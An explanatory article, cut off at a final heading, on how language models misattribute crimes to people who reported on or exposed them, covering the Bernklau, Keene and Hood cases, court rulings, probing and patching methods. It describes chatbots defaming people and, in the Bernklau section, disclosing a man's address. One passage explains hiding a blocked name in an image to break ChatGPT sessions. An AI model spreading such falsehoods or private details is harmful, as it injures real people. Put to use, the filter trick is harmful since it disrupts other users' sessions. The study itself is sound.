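# How language models mistake a person who discusses something for the person it is about

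## What the error is and where in a model it can arise

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and use them to build chatbots and search engines, which people use to look up other people. In one recurring kind of false answer, the model attributes something true of a person in a news story to someone who only covered the story or gave evidence in the case.

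Role confusion means giving someone who reports, studies or witnesses something the attributes of the person or thing described. (The phrase can also mean a chatbot's confusing the user's turns with its own, which is a separate problem.) Microsoft's Copilot called Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, a criminal, and Google's AI Overviews called James Keene, an informant, a murderer. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) recounts the same error about the Australian mayor Brian Hood, who had alerted the authorities to foreign bribery by agents of a banknote-printing business. In 2023, ChatGPT's answers falsely stated that he had been convicted and jailed over the bribes.

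An invented sentence makes the error easier to take apart:

> Mara Voss reported on the trial of Otto Lind, who was convicted of fraud.

Suppose that Voss has never faced a charge of any kind, and that a model answers a question about Voss with "Mara Voss was convicted of fraud." Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, give the example (France, capital_city, Paris). The Voss sentence and the model's answer come out like this:

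| Fact triple | True or false | Do subject and object both appear in the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| (Voss, reported on, trial of Lind) | True | Yes |
| (Lind, convicted of, fraud) | True | Yes |
| (Voss, convicted of, fraud) | False | Yes |

The last column shows the source of the trouble. Co-occurrence means that two words or names appear near each other in text, regardless of how the text relates them. By that measure, Voss and Lind are equally associated with "fraud", since each name appears once within fourteen words of it. The two cases differ in predication, the statement that a particular entity (here a person) has a particular attribute. The grammar assigns the attribute to Lind, because "who" refers to Lind.

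A real archive would make matters worse for Voss, who may have covered forty fraud trials, with a byline on every article, while Lind stood trial only once. "Voss" would then appear near "fraud" and "convicted" far more often than "Lind" does. Zhang and colleagues define a subject h, relation r and object t as statistically co-occurring if p(t, r, h) > p(t′, r, h) for every rival object t′, where p is the probability that the words appear together in a passage. If h is "Voss", r is "convicted of" and t is "fraud", a reporter who mostly covers fraud satisfies the inequality, which doesn't require the triple to be true.

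### Two errors that look similar

Jeffery Battle, who teaches and writes about aviation as "The Aerospace Professor", has nearly the same name as Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist who tried to join the Taliban. According to the professor's 2023 complaint, a Bing search for "Jeffery Battle" produced a paragraph that listed the professor's degrees, Air Force service and university post and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The paragraph linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. Browning calls this libel by juxtaposition, because each statement was true of one of the men but the paragraph presented them as the same person.

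Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million. The judge held that Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service, and therefore sent the dispute to private arbitration and stayed the case (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). The docket still showed no result a year later, when Lambert (2025) wrote *Defamation in the AI Age*. The ruling does not establish how Bing came to combine the two biographies.

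In the Battle error, a system fails to tell apart two people with nearly the same name. It could in principle avoid this by attending to the spelling or the middle name. That would not help in the case of Voss, whose name is nothing like Lind's. In role confusion, the text names two different people and states how they are related, but the system still assigns the attribute to the wrong one.

Invention is the other closely related error. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT named the radio host Mark Walters as the defendant and described him as a treasurer who had embezzled from the foundation. Browning notes that Walters appears nowhere in the lawsuit, which accuses nobody of embezzlement. The invention was more complete in the case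 of the law professor Jonathan Turley, whom ChatGPT accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that does not exist.

A workable test for role confusion is whether a document exists that names the victim in an innocent role and gives the damaging attribute to someone else. The Voss sentence is such a document, but the lawsuit in the Walters case is not. The boundary is not always clear, since outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data, and Browning classes the Hood case as hallucination, alongside plain inventions. It fits better under role confusion, because the bribery was real and Hood helped expose it.

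### How a transformer produces an answer

Today's chatbots run mostly on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

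Every layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "convicted" can take in something from the vector at "Lind". The feed-forward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and the feed-forward layers as often retrieving stored facts. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, at each position:

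h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream, the vector after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and F(ℓ) are what attention and the feed-forward layer add to it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can ask which layer, and which part of that layer, added a given piece of information.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and runs again, so it runs once for each token it generates.

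In these models, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In the Voss sentence, "Voss" comes before "Otto Lind" and "convicted", so the vector at that first "Voss" cannot contain anything about the conviction. The model has to make any link between a person and the fraud at a later position, where both names are available to attention.

Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what attention and the feed-forward layers do. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for example to make the model answer questions helpfully or, in experiments, to teach it new facts.

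Pretraining rewards good prediction and has no separate step that checks who did what. Zhang and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards learning co-occurrence, which is quicker and easier than learning the fact itself. If forty articles put "fraud" soon after "Voss", raising the probability of "fraud" after "Voss" improves the predictions whether or not the weights also record who was on trial.

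### Recall from memory and reading from context

Lincroft and colleagues point out that a single run of a model can draw only on the trained weights and the text in the prompt. Recall from memory means answering from what training stored in the weights, and reading from context means answering from the prompt.

A search assistant draws on both the text in its prompt and the associations in its weights. Suppose someone types "Who is Mara Voss?" A search component fetches a few web pages, say a staff biography and Voss's article on the Lind trial, and places their text in the prompt with the question for the model to answer. "Voss is a court reporter" may come from the biography. "Voss was convicted of fraud" may come from a wrong association that the model formed while processing the article, from one that pretraining had already left in the weights, or from the two reinforcing each other.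 The sentence looks the same in every case. A link beside the answer identifies a page that the search found, but it does not show where the mistake arose. The Wikipedia link in the Battle paragraph makes it likely, but not certain, that the mistake there arose from the text in the prompt.

A model can answer a question wrongly from memory even when its weights encode the right answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing word, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer without first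 working through intermediate steps. Newer models have since replaced both. The benchmark also did not single out reporters or witnesses, so it doesn't measure how often models mistake them for the people they discuss.

### Linear probes and activation patching

Researchers study what happened inside a model by working with its activations, the vectors at each layer and position. Two methods are common in the experiments on names and facts.

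A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For the Voss case, they might write thousands of similar sentences with different names, repeat one of the two names after each ("... convicted of fraud. Voss"), and record the activation vector h at that repeated name. The label is 1 if the person was the convict and 0 otherwise. Training finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b positive for convicts and negative for everyone else, and the researchers then test the probe on new sentences. They would need to vary the word order, or the probe might succeed just by detecting which name came first. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control with random labels. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, which they call selectivity, helps show whether the probe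 found something in the model or merely had enough capacity to memorise.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with the features that most affected a model's true-or-false answers when altered, and found that many of the probe's features did little to drive those answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers artificially disturbed a model's activations while it processed a short list of sentences, then asked it where the disturbance was. A probe could locate the disturbance even when the model's answer was wrong. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier misses.

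Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model normally completes with "Rome". When they copied in the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered "Paris".

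In the Voss and Lind example, the second prompt would swap the names, so that Lind reports and Voss is tried. Both prompts would end with "The person convicted was", and a researcher would copy one vector at a time from the swapped run into the original. If copying a particular vector changes the model's answer from "Lind" to "Voss", that vector contains information the model uses to identify who was convicted.

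A successful patch shows that an activation is enough to change the answer on the prompts tested. It cannot show that the activation is the only route to the answer, or exactly what information it carried. For example, the copied vector might have carried the person's name but not their role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that patching can put the model into an internal state that no ordinary text would produce. Probing and patching can also disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from positions where patching no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer at positions where probes recovered little information about the count.

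### Never learned, outweighed or unused

When a model answers that Voss was convicted of fraud, what became of the correct role? There are three candidate explanations.

It may never have been learned. The weights then link Voss with fraud and contain nothing about who was convicted, and no rewording of the question would bring out the right answer except by luck. (In the context case, the equivalent is that the model never formed the link between Lind and the conviction while processing the prompt.)

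The model may have learned the correct role but also a stronger association between Voss and fraud. In that case, the role pushes the answer in the right direction, but the association outweighs it. An experimenter could test this by changing how often Voss and fraud appear together while keeping every stated fact the same. If the answer changes with the frequency, that suggests the association is outweighing the role.

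The model may also contain the correct role information but not use it. In that case, a probe would find the correct role in the same run that produces the wrong sentence, but changing that information would not change the sentence. This is the hardest of the three possibilities to establish, because a model can hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues warn that removing one copy without effect does not prove that the others are unused.

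More than one of these explanations may be correct, and different models may fail in different ways. Probing and patching require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have for openly released models but not for Copilot or AI Overviews. For the public incidents, the evidence consists of the answers the systems displayed and the text of the web pages behind them.

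## The court reporter whom Copilot called a criminal

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials in Tübingen, in south-west Germany, and also writes a culture blog. In 2024 he saw an advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and used it to check how his articles were being received online. He typed only "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen".

Bernklau read Copilot's answers aloud in a German television report, and the video-translation company alugha hosts an English transcript. Copilot described him in one answer as a 54-year-old charged with abusing children and wards, and in another as a 37-year-old drug addict from Rastatt with a criminal record, who had escaped from custody or care and taken a hostage. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot also described him as an undertaker who exploited grieving women. When Bernklau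 asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed it and called it "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family". It also gave out his address and telephone number, with directions.

All of these people were defendants in cases that Bernklau had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. The press accounts don't name the trials or compare Copilot's answers with his articles. But Bernklau cannot be both 54 and 37, and the abuse answer, as heise online quotes it, described him as confessing in court and showing remorse. That reads like a description of a particular defendant with Bernklau's name put in, although a language model can also invent such details.

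Copilot made another mistake that didn't involve a trial. Bernklau's blog mentioned "Totmacher", a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann, and Copilot named Bernklau as the play's author. The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) quotes an email in which he described this. This is also role confusion, though it concerns authorship rather than guilt.

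### Three days of silence

Bernklau took the matter to the Bavarian data protection authority, which contacted Microsoft. Microsoft promised to delete the false content, and the accusations disappeared for three days. Then Copilot produced the same stories again. By the time he wrote to The Register, his name seemed to be blocked from Copilot completely, but he said that things had been changing "daily, even hourly, for three months". (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* carries the date 16 August 2024, so the first false answers probably came earlier.)

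He also filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges, saying that no real person had written the accusations, and Bernklau told The Register that they had turned him down twice. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action", and it referred the television reporters to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Bernklau went public only as a last resort, because publicity would spread the slander further.

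Almost two years later, Ibrahim (2026) wrote in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, a short item for Deutsche Welle, that Bernklau had "initially failed" when he sought legal action. The item mentioned no later success. The prosecutors' reasoning concerned criminal law, so it did not rule out a civil claim against the company itself. The political association Campact brought a civil claim in Hamburg against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement about government funding by xAI's chatbot Grok. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* dates the case to September 2025.

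Copilot's answers about Bernklau eventually changed. On 22 September 2024, it told a user in the United States that Bernklau was innocent and that an AI system had falsely accused him. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) presents this as an automatic reply that Microsoft had engineered, but Copilot may simply have found the correction in the news, as any system that searched the web could once the story was reported. The Decoder's writer received a similar answer from Copilot, based on the broadcaster SWR's report of the affair, and another from Perplexity, a search chatbot that Microsoft does not run.

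### Does the byline explain it?

The best-known explanation of the case is in the Nieman Lab article by Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University. Thorne attributes the error to co-occurrence, meaning that Bernklau's name appeared on years of articles about abuse, violence and fraud, so Copilot answered a question about him with words for crimes.

Thorne did not inspect Copilot, and writes only that the articles "must presumably" have been in the training data. Even if they were, nearness to Bernklau's name doesn't fully explain the error. Court reports also mention judges, prosecutors, lawyers and witnesses, so if nearness were all that mattered, Copilot might as easily have called him a judge.

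It's also odd that the model did not produce the word "reporter", which one would expect to appear near a reporter's name. One possible reason is that bylines seldom include it. Readers infer from the name above an article that this person wrote it, while the article states outright, often several times, what the defendant did. The training text may therefore have contained thousands of explicit statements about defendants and very few like "Martin Bernklau is a court reporter". This is a guess, and testing it would require the training data or an experiment that varies how often the text states the role. Researchers have run fine-tuning experiments on the more basic question of what a model learns from co-occurrence alone.

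The byline account also assumes that the model made the mistake while recalling from memory. Copilot combined a language model with results from Microsoft's search engine Bing, so the model could instead have made the mistake while reading Bernklau's articles in its prompt. Nobody outside Microsoft has inspected the system, but a test by Bernklau offers some evidence. He entered the name and town of a criminal judge he knew. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier, in which the court convicted a psychotherapist of sexual abuse.

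A ruling only weeks old is unlikely to have been in the model's training data, since developers collect that data months before they release a model. The link between the judge and the crime therefore probably came from web pages that Copilot had just retrieved. Judges, unlike reporters, also don't have bylines on stories about crimes. If Bernklau's account is accurate, Copilot could call the wrong person a criminal by misreading a page, even without years of articles linking that person's name to crimes. But this was a single test, and The Register had only his word for it.

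Copilot did not always seem to search in the same way. When The Register's correspondent asked it for their own articles, it listed titles that did not exist, on topics the correspondent had covered. The same query later returned real articles with links. The first answer looks like recall from memory and the second like reading from context. Bernklau's false biographies could have come from either or both. The frequent changes he saw don't settle the matter, because search results change, companies adjust their filters, and chatbots usually pick among likely words partly at random. The sources that The Decoder found, which included a video of the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem, don't settle it either, because they accompanied a later, correct answer about the scandal.

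### Brian Hood and the blocked names

ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian who exposed bribery, as guilty of it. In the early 2000s Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage, according to Wilding's *Test case tanks*. ChatGPT claimed that he had pleaded guilty, one of the claims listed in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023). Hood told the Australian newspaper The Courier that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places, before falsely adding that he got 30 months in jail.

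This is a clear case of role confusion, since public documents record what Hood did. ChatGPT in early 2023 usually answered without searching the web, so the mistake almost certainly came from its training. The correct paragraphs show that the model had learned much about the scandal and still gave Hood the wrong part in it. Hood had no archive of crime reports under his name. He was an insider in one affair, like the informant James Keene, and he worked for the company at the centre of it. If the model had not retained his role, his guilt would be a plausible guess.

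Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct ChatGPT's answers. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI resolved the case by agreeing within the deadline to filter out the false statements. But Hood said that OpenAI at first ignored the letter, then replied aggressively, and that he gave up the planned lawsuit mainly because he couldn't afford it. He also said that OpenAI had corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when someone asked about his past.

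That error message was an early example of blocking a name. Ars Technica found in December 2024 that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever "Brian Hood" came up. The same happened with Jonathan Turley, the law professor about whom it had invented a harassment scandal, and with at least three other names. A fixed filter outside the model checked the text and stopped it before the user could see it. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the block did not depend on changing the model's weights, and any wrong associations in them could remain. OpenAI did not tell Ars Technica why it chose these names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called the magazine's explanation speculation, which Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards disputed.

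Blocking stops the false statement, at least in the product that has the filter, but it also stops every true statement about the same person. ChatGPT could no longer call Hood a criminal or credit him with exposing the bribery. Bernklau had used Copilot to see how his articles were received, and a block would keep his work out of the answers along with the accusations. European data protection law gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, but according to heise online, OpenAI says it can only filter or block all data about a person.

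The filter also causes problems for other people. For a time ChatGPT also refused to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share. OpenAI called this a glitch and removed the block. While the block was in place, the engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint lettering inside an image and showed that this was enough to end a stranger's session. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could use a blocked name the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

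### Marietje Schaake, a doubtful case

Marietje Schaake served in the European Parliament for ten years and then worked on technology policy at Stanford University. In 2022 her colleague Jen King asked BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" It replied that the answer depended on who was asked, and that "some governments and two international organizations" considered Schaake one. It then accurately summarized her political career. The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) reports that Schaake could not think of any group that would describe her that way.

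Unlike Bernklau, who asked about a person and was told about a crime, King asked about a crime without naming anyone, and BlenderBot named a person. The Daily Dot's *AI cannot be an excuse* reports that Meta later sent a reporter its own screenshot, in which BlenderBot denied that Schaake was a terrorist. The answers may have differed because of the question's wording or because of an update, and Meta chose which screenshot to send.

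The case only superficially resembles role confusion. It would be role confusion if BlenderBot had drawn on a text in which Schaake discussed terrorists. As a former legislator, she may well have discussed them, but no such text has come to light. Futurism suggested, without offering evidence, that her work on spyware and privacy might have caused the mix-up. Meta said the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into one incorrect sentence, which, if correct, makes the error closer to invention than to role confusion.

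### How often does this happen?

News stories are a poor guide to how often this mistake happens, because journalists wrote about the court reporter whom Copilot called a child abuser and had no reason to write about people it described correctly. The Register's technology correspondent typed in a name and got a passable summary.

To measure how often chatbots make this mistake, researchers would need to choose a list of court reporters, judges and lawyers in advance, ask the same question about each person many times, and count the answers that wrongly attributed to that person an act from a case they had covered or handled. They would also need a comparison group, such as sports reporters, because a chatbot that invents crimes for everyone has a different fault. Bernklau's experiment with the judge took the right form but tested only one person.

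### Speakers who take on the traits they describe

People make a milder version of this mistake, which psychologists call spontaneous trait transference. In a 1998 paper of that name, John Skowronski, Donal Carlston and colleagues showed participants photographs of people, each with a short statement in which that person described someone else's behaviour, such as an acquaintance kicking a puppy. Later the participants memorised pairs of faces and trait words. They remembered a pair better when the word matched the behaviour that person had described, so they more easily remembered "cruel" with the face of the person who had told the puppy story. They also rated such speakers as having more of the trait themselves.

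The researchers tested whether participants were reasoning that someone who talks about cruelty is likely to be cruel, and found that the effect persisted where there was no logical basis for that inference. *Linking Versus Thinking* (Carlston and Skowronski, 2005) compared people who described others with people who described their own behaviour. Participants who heard about a speaker's own behaviour formed a broader impression, which extended to other good or bad traits. When the speaker described someone else, the effect was weaker and stayed close to the trait mentioned, as one would expect if participants had merely linked a face and a word in memory without judging the speaker's character.

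The human error clearly resembles what Thorne describes in Copilot, but it is much smaller. Participants rated the teller of the puppy story as somewhat crueller, which is far from saying that the teller had kicked the puppy. Copilot described Bernklau as a criminal who had been charged and had confessed.

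## The informant whom Google's AI Overviews called a murderer

The false answers about James Keene appeared in Google's AI Overviews, short summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. The answers came with a link to their supposed source, which makes his case easier to study than Martin Bernklau's. Nobody outside Microsoft knows which pages, if any, Copilot retrieved when it described Bernklau as a criminal.

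Keene sold marijuana from his teens, pleaded guilty in the 1990s to conspiring to distribute drugs, and received a ten-year sentence. About seven months into it, the FBI offered to free him with a clean record if he transferred to the prison that held Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, befriended him, and came back with evidence. Hall had confessed to killing 15-year-old Jessica Roach and then retracted the confession, and the FBI feared that he would win his appeal. Keene got him to talk, and Hall lost the appeal. Keene's 2010 memoir of the operation became the Apple TV+ series *Black Bird* in 2022.

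Keene sued Google in 2025 over at least four overviews that he says appeared between 24 May and 27 June of that year. The law professor Eugene Volokh lists them in an article for Reason:

| Search | What the overview stated about Keene | Did the court let the claim go forward? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was "serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions" | Yes |
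| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was "serving a life sentence without parole for the murders of three women" | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He "was convicted of drug trafficking" | No |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | He was "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina" | Yes |

Each overview cited a Wikipedia page and linked to it. According to the complaint, the page did not contain the false statements.

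### The sentence about Butner

The page very probably did contain the words of the Butner overview, but they described Hall. Cliffipedia's *Jimmy Keene* carries what appears to be an earlier version of the Wikipedia article. This copy is undated, but the latest date in its references is March 2025, two months before the first disputed overview. Its account of the FBI operation ends with the statement that Hall remains in prison and has confessed to over twenty murders. The next sentence is "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina."

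Anyone who reads the whole paragraph knows that "he" is Hall. Placed alone under a question about Keene, the same sentence becomes a false statement about Keene. Google's system may have copied the sentence without working out whom it described. Or it may have tried to work that out and chosen Keene, who is the subject of the article and whom "he" usually means there.

The close match suggests that the model made the mistake while reading the page. It isn't proof, since models also train on Wikipedia and can reproduce its sentences from memory, and the article may have read differently in June.

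The searches may have contributed too. The article doesn't give Keene's net worth, so a model that relied on it could not answer that question. It also doesn't say where Keene is now, but it does say where Hall is. A system looking for text about whether someone is still alive might therefore pick the sentences about Hall. This is a guess, because Google has not disclosed how its system chose the text.

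### What moved from Hall to Keene

Comparing the two men's records with the overviews shows which attributes changed hands:

| Attribute | Keene | Hall | Overviews about Keene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Conspiracy to distribute drugs, later expunged | Kidnapping of Jessica Roach | "Multiple convictions"; drug trafficking |
| Sentence | Ten years, of which he served 17 months | Life without parole | Life without parole |
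| Prison | Medical Center for Federal Prisoners during the operation; now free | The same medical center at that time; now Butner | Butner |
| Victims | None | Suspected of dozens of murders; confessed to many and recanted; no murder conviction | Three murdered women |

The overview described Hall's life sentence and prison correctly but attributed them to Keene. The murders also clearly come from Hall's story, but no court has convicted him of murder, and his life sentence is for kidnapping. The statement about three murdered women would therefore have been false even about Hall. The model may have guessed that a suspected serial killer serving life must be serving it for murder. The number three has no obvious source in the article.

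The drug-trafficking overview roughly described Keene's own conviction, although it left out the expungement, and it included nothing from Hall's case. Google's system could therefore produce information about Keene's crime in answer to the same search that attributed Hall's sentence to him, so a complete lack of information about Keene can't explain the error. The displayed answers can't show whether the model ever represented the two men's roles separately.

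### Did Keene's own conviction make the error easier?

Keene really had been a federal prisoner, unlike Bernklau or Brian Hood. The phrase "without parole" may have fitted Keene as well as the man he informed on, since Bustle describes Keene's original sentence as one without the possibility of parole.

If a model begins an answer with "Keene received a sentence of", the words so far are true of both Keene and Hall. The next words should be "ten years" for Keene and "life" for Hall, and "without parole" could follow either. A single wrong choice would therefore give Keene Hall's sentence. A model has to make more errors to turn a court reporter into a convict, because the reporter has no conviction or sentence.

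This is an inference from how language models generate text, and the lawsuit contains no direct evidence for it. Bernklau's case shows that the error can occur without a criminal record. To test whether a record makes the error more likely, an experimenter could rewrite the Wikipedia article so that Keene is a prison chaplain with no convictions, leave the sentences about Hall unchanged, and ask an open model the same questions many times with each version. If the model attributed a life sentence to Keene less often when he was a chaplain, that would support the inference, but it would not show what happened inside Google's product.

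### Why the link did not help Google

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let the case go forward on the three overviews that mentioned a life sentence. He was deciding whether to dismiss the case early and had to treat Keene's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the overviews appeared as Keene describes them. Keene also alleges that he complained to Google three times, and that each time Google apologised and blamed an error by its AI.

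Google argued that users could easily have checked the overviews against the linked article. Durkin answered that the cases Google cited did not support the idea that a link to a correct source cancels a defamatory statement. He reasoned that someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants a fact and would discover the contradiction only by reading the article, which many people would have no reason to do. In his view, the citation made the statement more convincing because it suggested that the overview summarised facts anyone could verify.

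He contrasted this with Mark Walters's case against OpenAI, in which a journalist had chosen to use a chatbot, had seen it invent things before, and had received several warnings that its answers could be wrong.

Google also relied on a disclaimer that overviews "may include mistakes". It argued in a brief of 12 January 2026 that ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact because of such disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Keene's lawyers say they saw no disclaimer in their test searches. Durkin left that dispute for later.

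### The sentence returns

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes the complaint, whose claims all remain allegations.

According to the complaint, an overview on 15 June 2026 included the sentence "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." This matches the Wikipedia article word for word, including the pronoun. If the allegation is correct, the error came back almost a year after Keene first complained, so whatever Google did in response had not reliably prevented it. The false stories about Bernklau had also returned after Microsoft promised to delete them.

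The complaint lists other new statements, which exaggerate Keene's own crime. One overview in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The next day an overview gave the right length for his prison sentence but said that the conspiracy had involved weapons as well as marijuana. Keene says that he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. These statements take nothing recognisable from Hall, so they are not role confusion, and correcting the pronoun in the Butner answer would not fix them.

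When Bot Mutiny reported on the filing a day later, it found no response from Google on the docket it had reviewed.

### Two publishers in Munich

A German court has considered an AI Overview that gave two publishers the misconduct of other companies. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 with the case number 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court granted most of a preliminary injunction against Google. (PPC Land (2026) carries an English translation.)

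One of the publishers runs an online bookshop called Verlagshaus24 and owns the other, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview began with "yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. Another described invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never happened.

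The overviews' leading source was a law firm's article warning about a different company, which UTS (2026), an account from the University of Technology Sydney, describes as actually suspected of illegal practices. The court found that the claim about the telephone calls clearly rested on this article, which never mentions the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the companies whose conduct the overviews attributed to them.

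In Keene's case, the Wikipedia article names both Keene and Hall and explains how they are related, so a careful reader can tell them apart. The law firm's article did not mention the publishers, so it could not have explained how they were related to its target. The Munich error therefore narrowly fails the test for role confusion, which requires a document that names the victim in an innocent role.

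The publishers may have been drawn into the story because the search put their name next to "scam". Google's system may have retrieved warnings about scams, and the model may have treated all of them as being about the business in the question. The judgment does not establish this. Similar names are another possible cause, since a later overview included an express warning not to confuse the business with a dubious one mentioned in a similar context. The published judgment removes the other companies' names, so it is hard to tell how similar they were.

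Google showed the court customer reviews that complained about the publishers' undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges replied that nobody had verified the reviews, which came from dissatisfied customers and did not describe people being tricked into subscriptions. The overviews may still have combined real complaints about the publishers with another company's conduct. They could similarly have combined Keene's conviction with another person's crime.

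The court's findings are provisional. The court accepted a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. The court declined to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm, because they had not shown that it was false.

### Google's defence and the problem of checking

Google argued in Munich that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, without adopting it as its own. It would then be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, as with ordinary search results. The court disagreed because the overviews organised the material in their own way and contained statements that no linked page made. Like Durkin, it held that a reader's ability to check the links did not excuse a false statement. It compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, which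 people often read without reading the article.

Google also said that the disputed text no longer appeared. But the publishers had obtained a similar overview eight days after sending a warning letter, and the court found that Google could not rule out that the text would return. Xpert.Digital quotes a response, evidently from Google, that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal.

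The judges thought that Google could at least compare an overview with its source pages. That should catch the Munich error fairly easily, since the publishers' names do not appear in the article that supposedly described their conduct. Keene's case is harder because a program that only looked for matching words would find the Butner sentence in the Wikipedia article and approve it. To reject the sentence, the program would have to identify "he" as Hall.

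## How a model recalls a fact about a person, and how it credited a researcher with the wrong paper

Anthropic makes the Claude models, so unlike the outsiders who studied Copilot and AI Overviews, its researchers could look inside a model that got a fact about a person wrong. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

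Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this happened. The prompt contained only the question, so Haiku answered from memory. The error is arguably a mild case of role confusion, since Karpathy co-wrote a 2015 review of the ImageNet competition that discusses this work and credits it to its real authors. But nobody has linked Haiku's answer to that review or to any other text. Lindsey and colleagues consider the answer a reasonable guess about a deep learning researcher. They wanted to explain why the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

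### Following an answer through the model

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's feed-forward layers that uses 30 million "features". Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activate them, then mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced an answer.

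The map describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers strengthened or weakened chosen features in Haiku and checked whether its answer changed as the map predicted. For example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

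### A refusal that familiar names switch off

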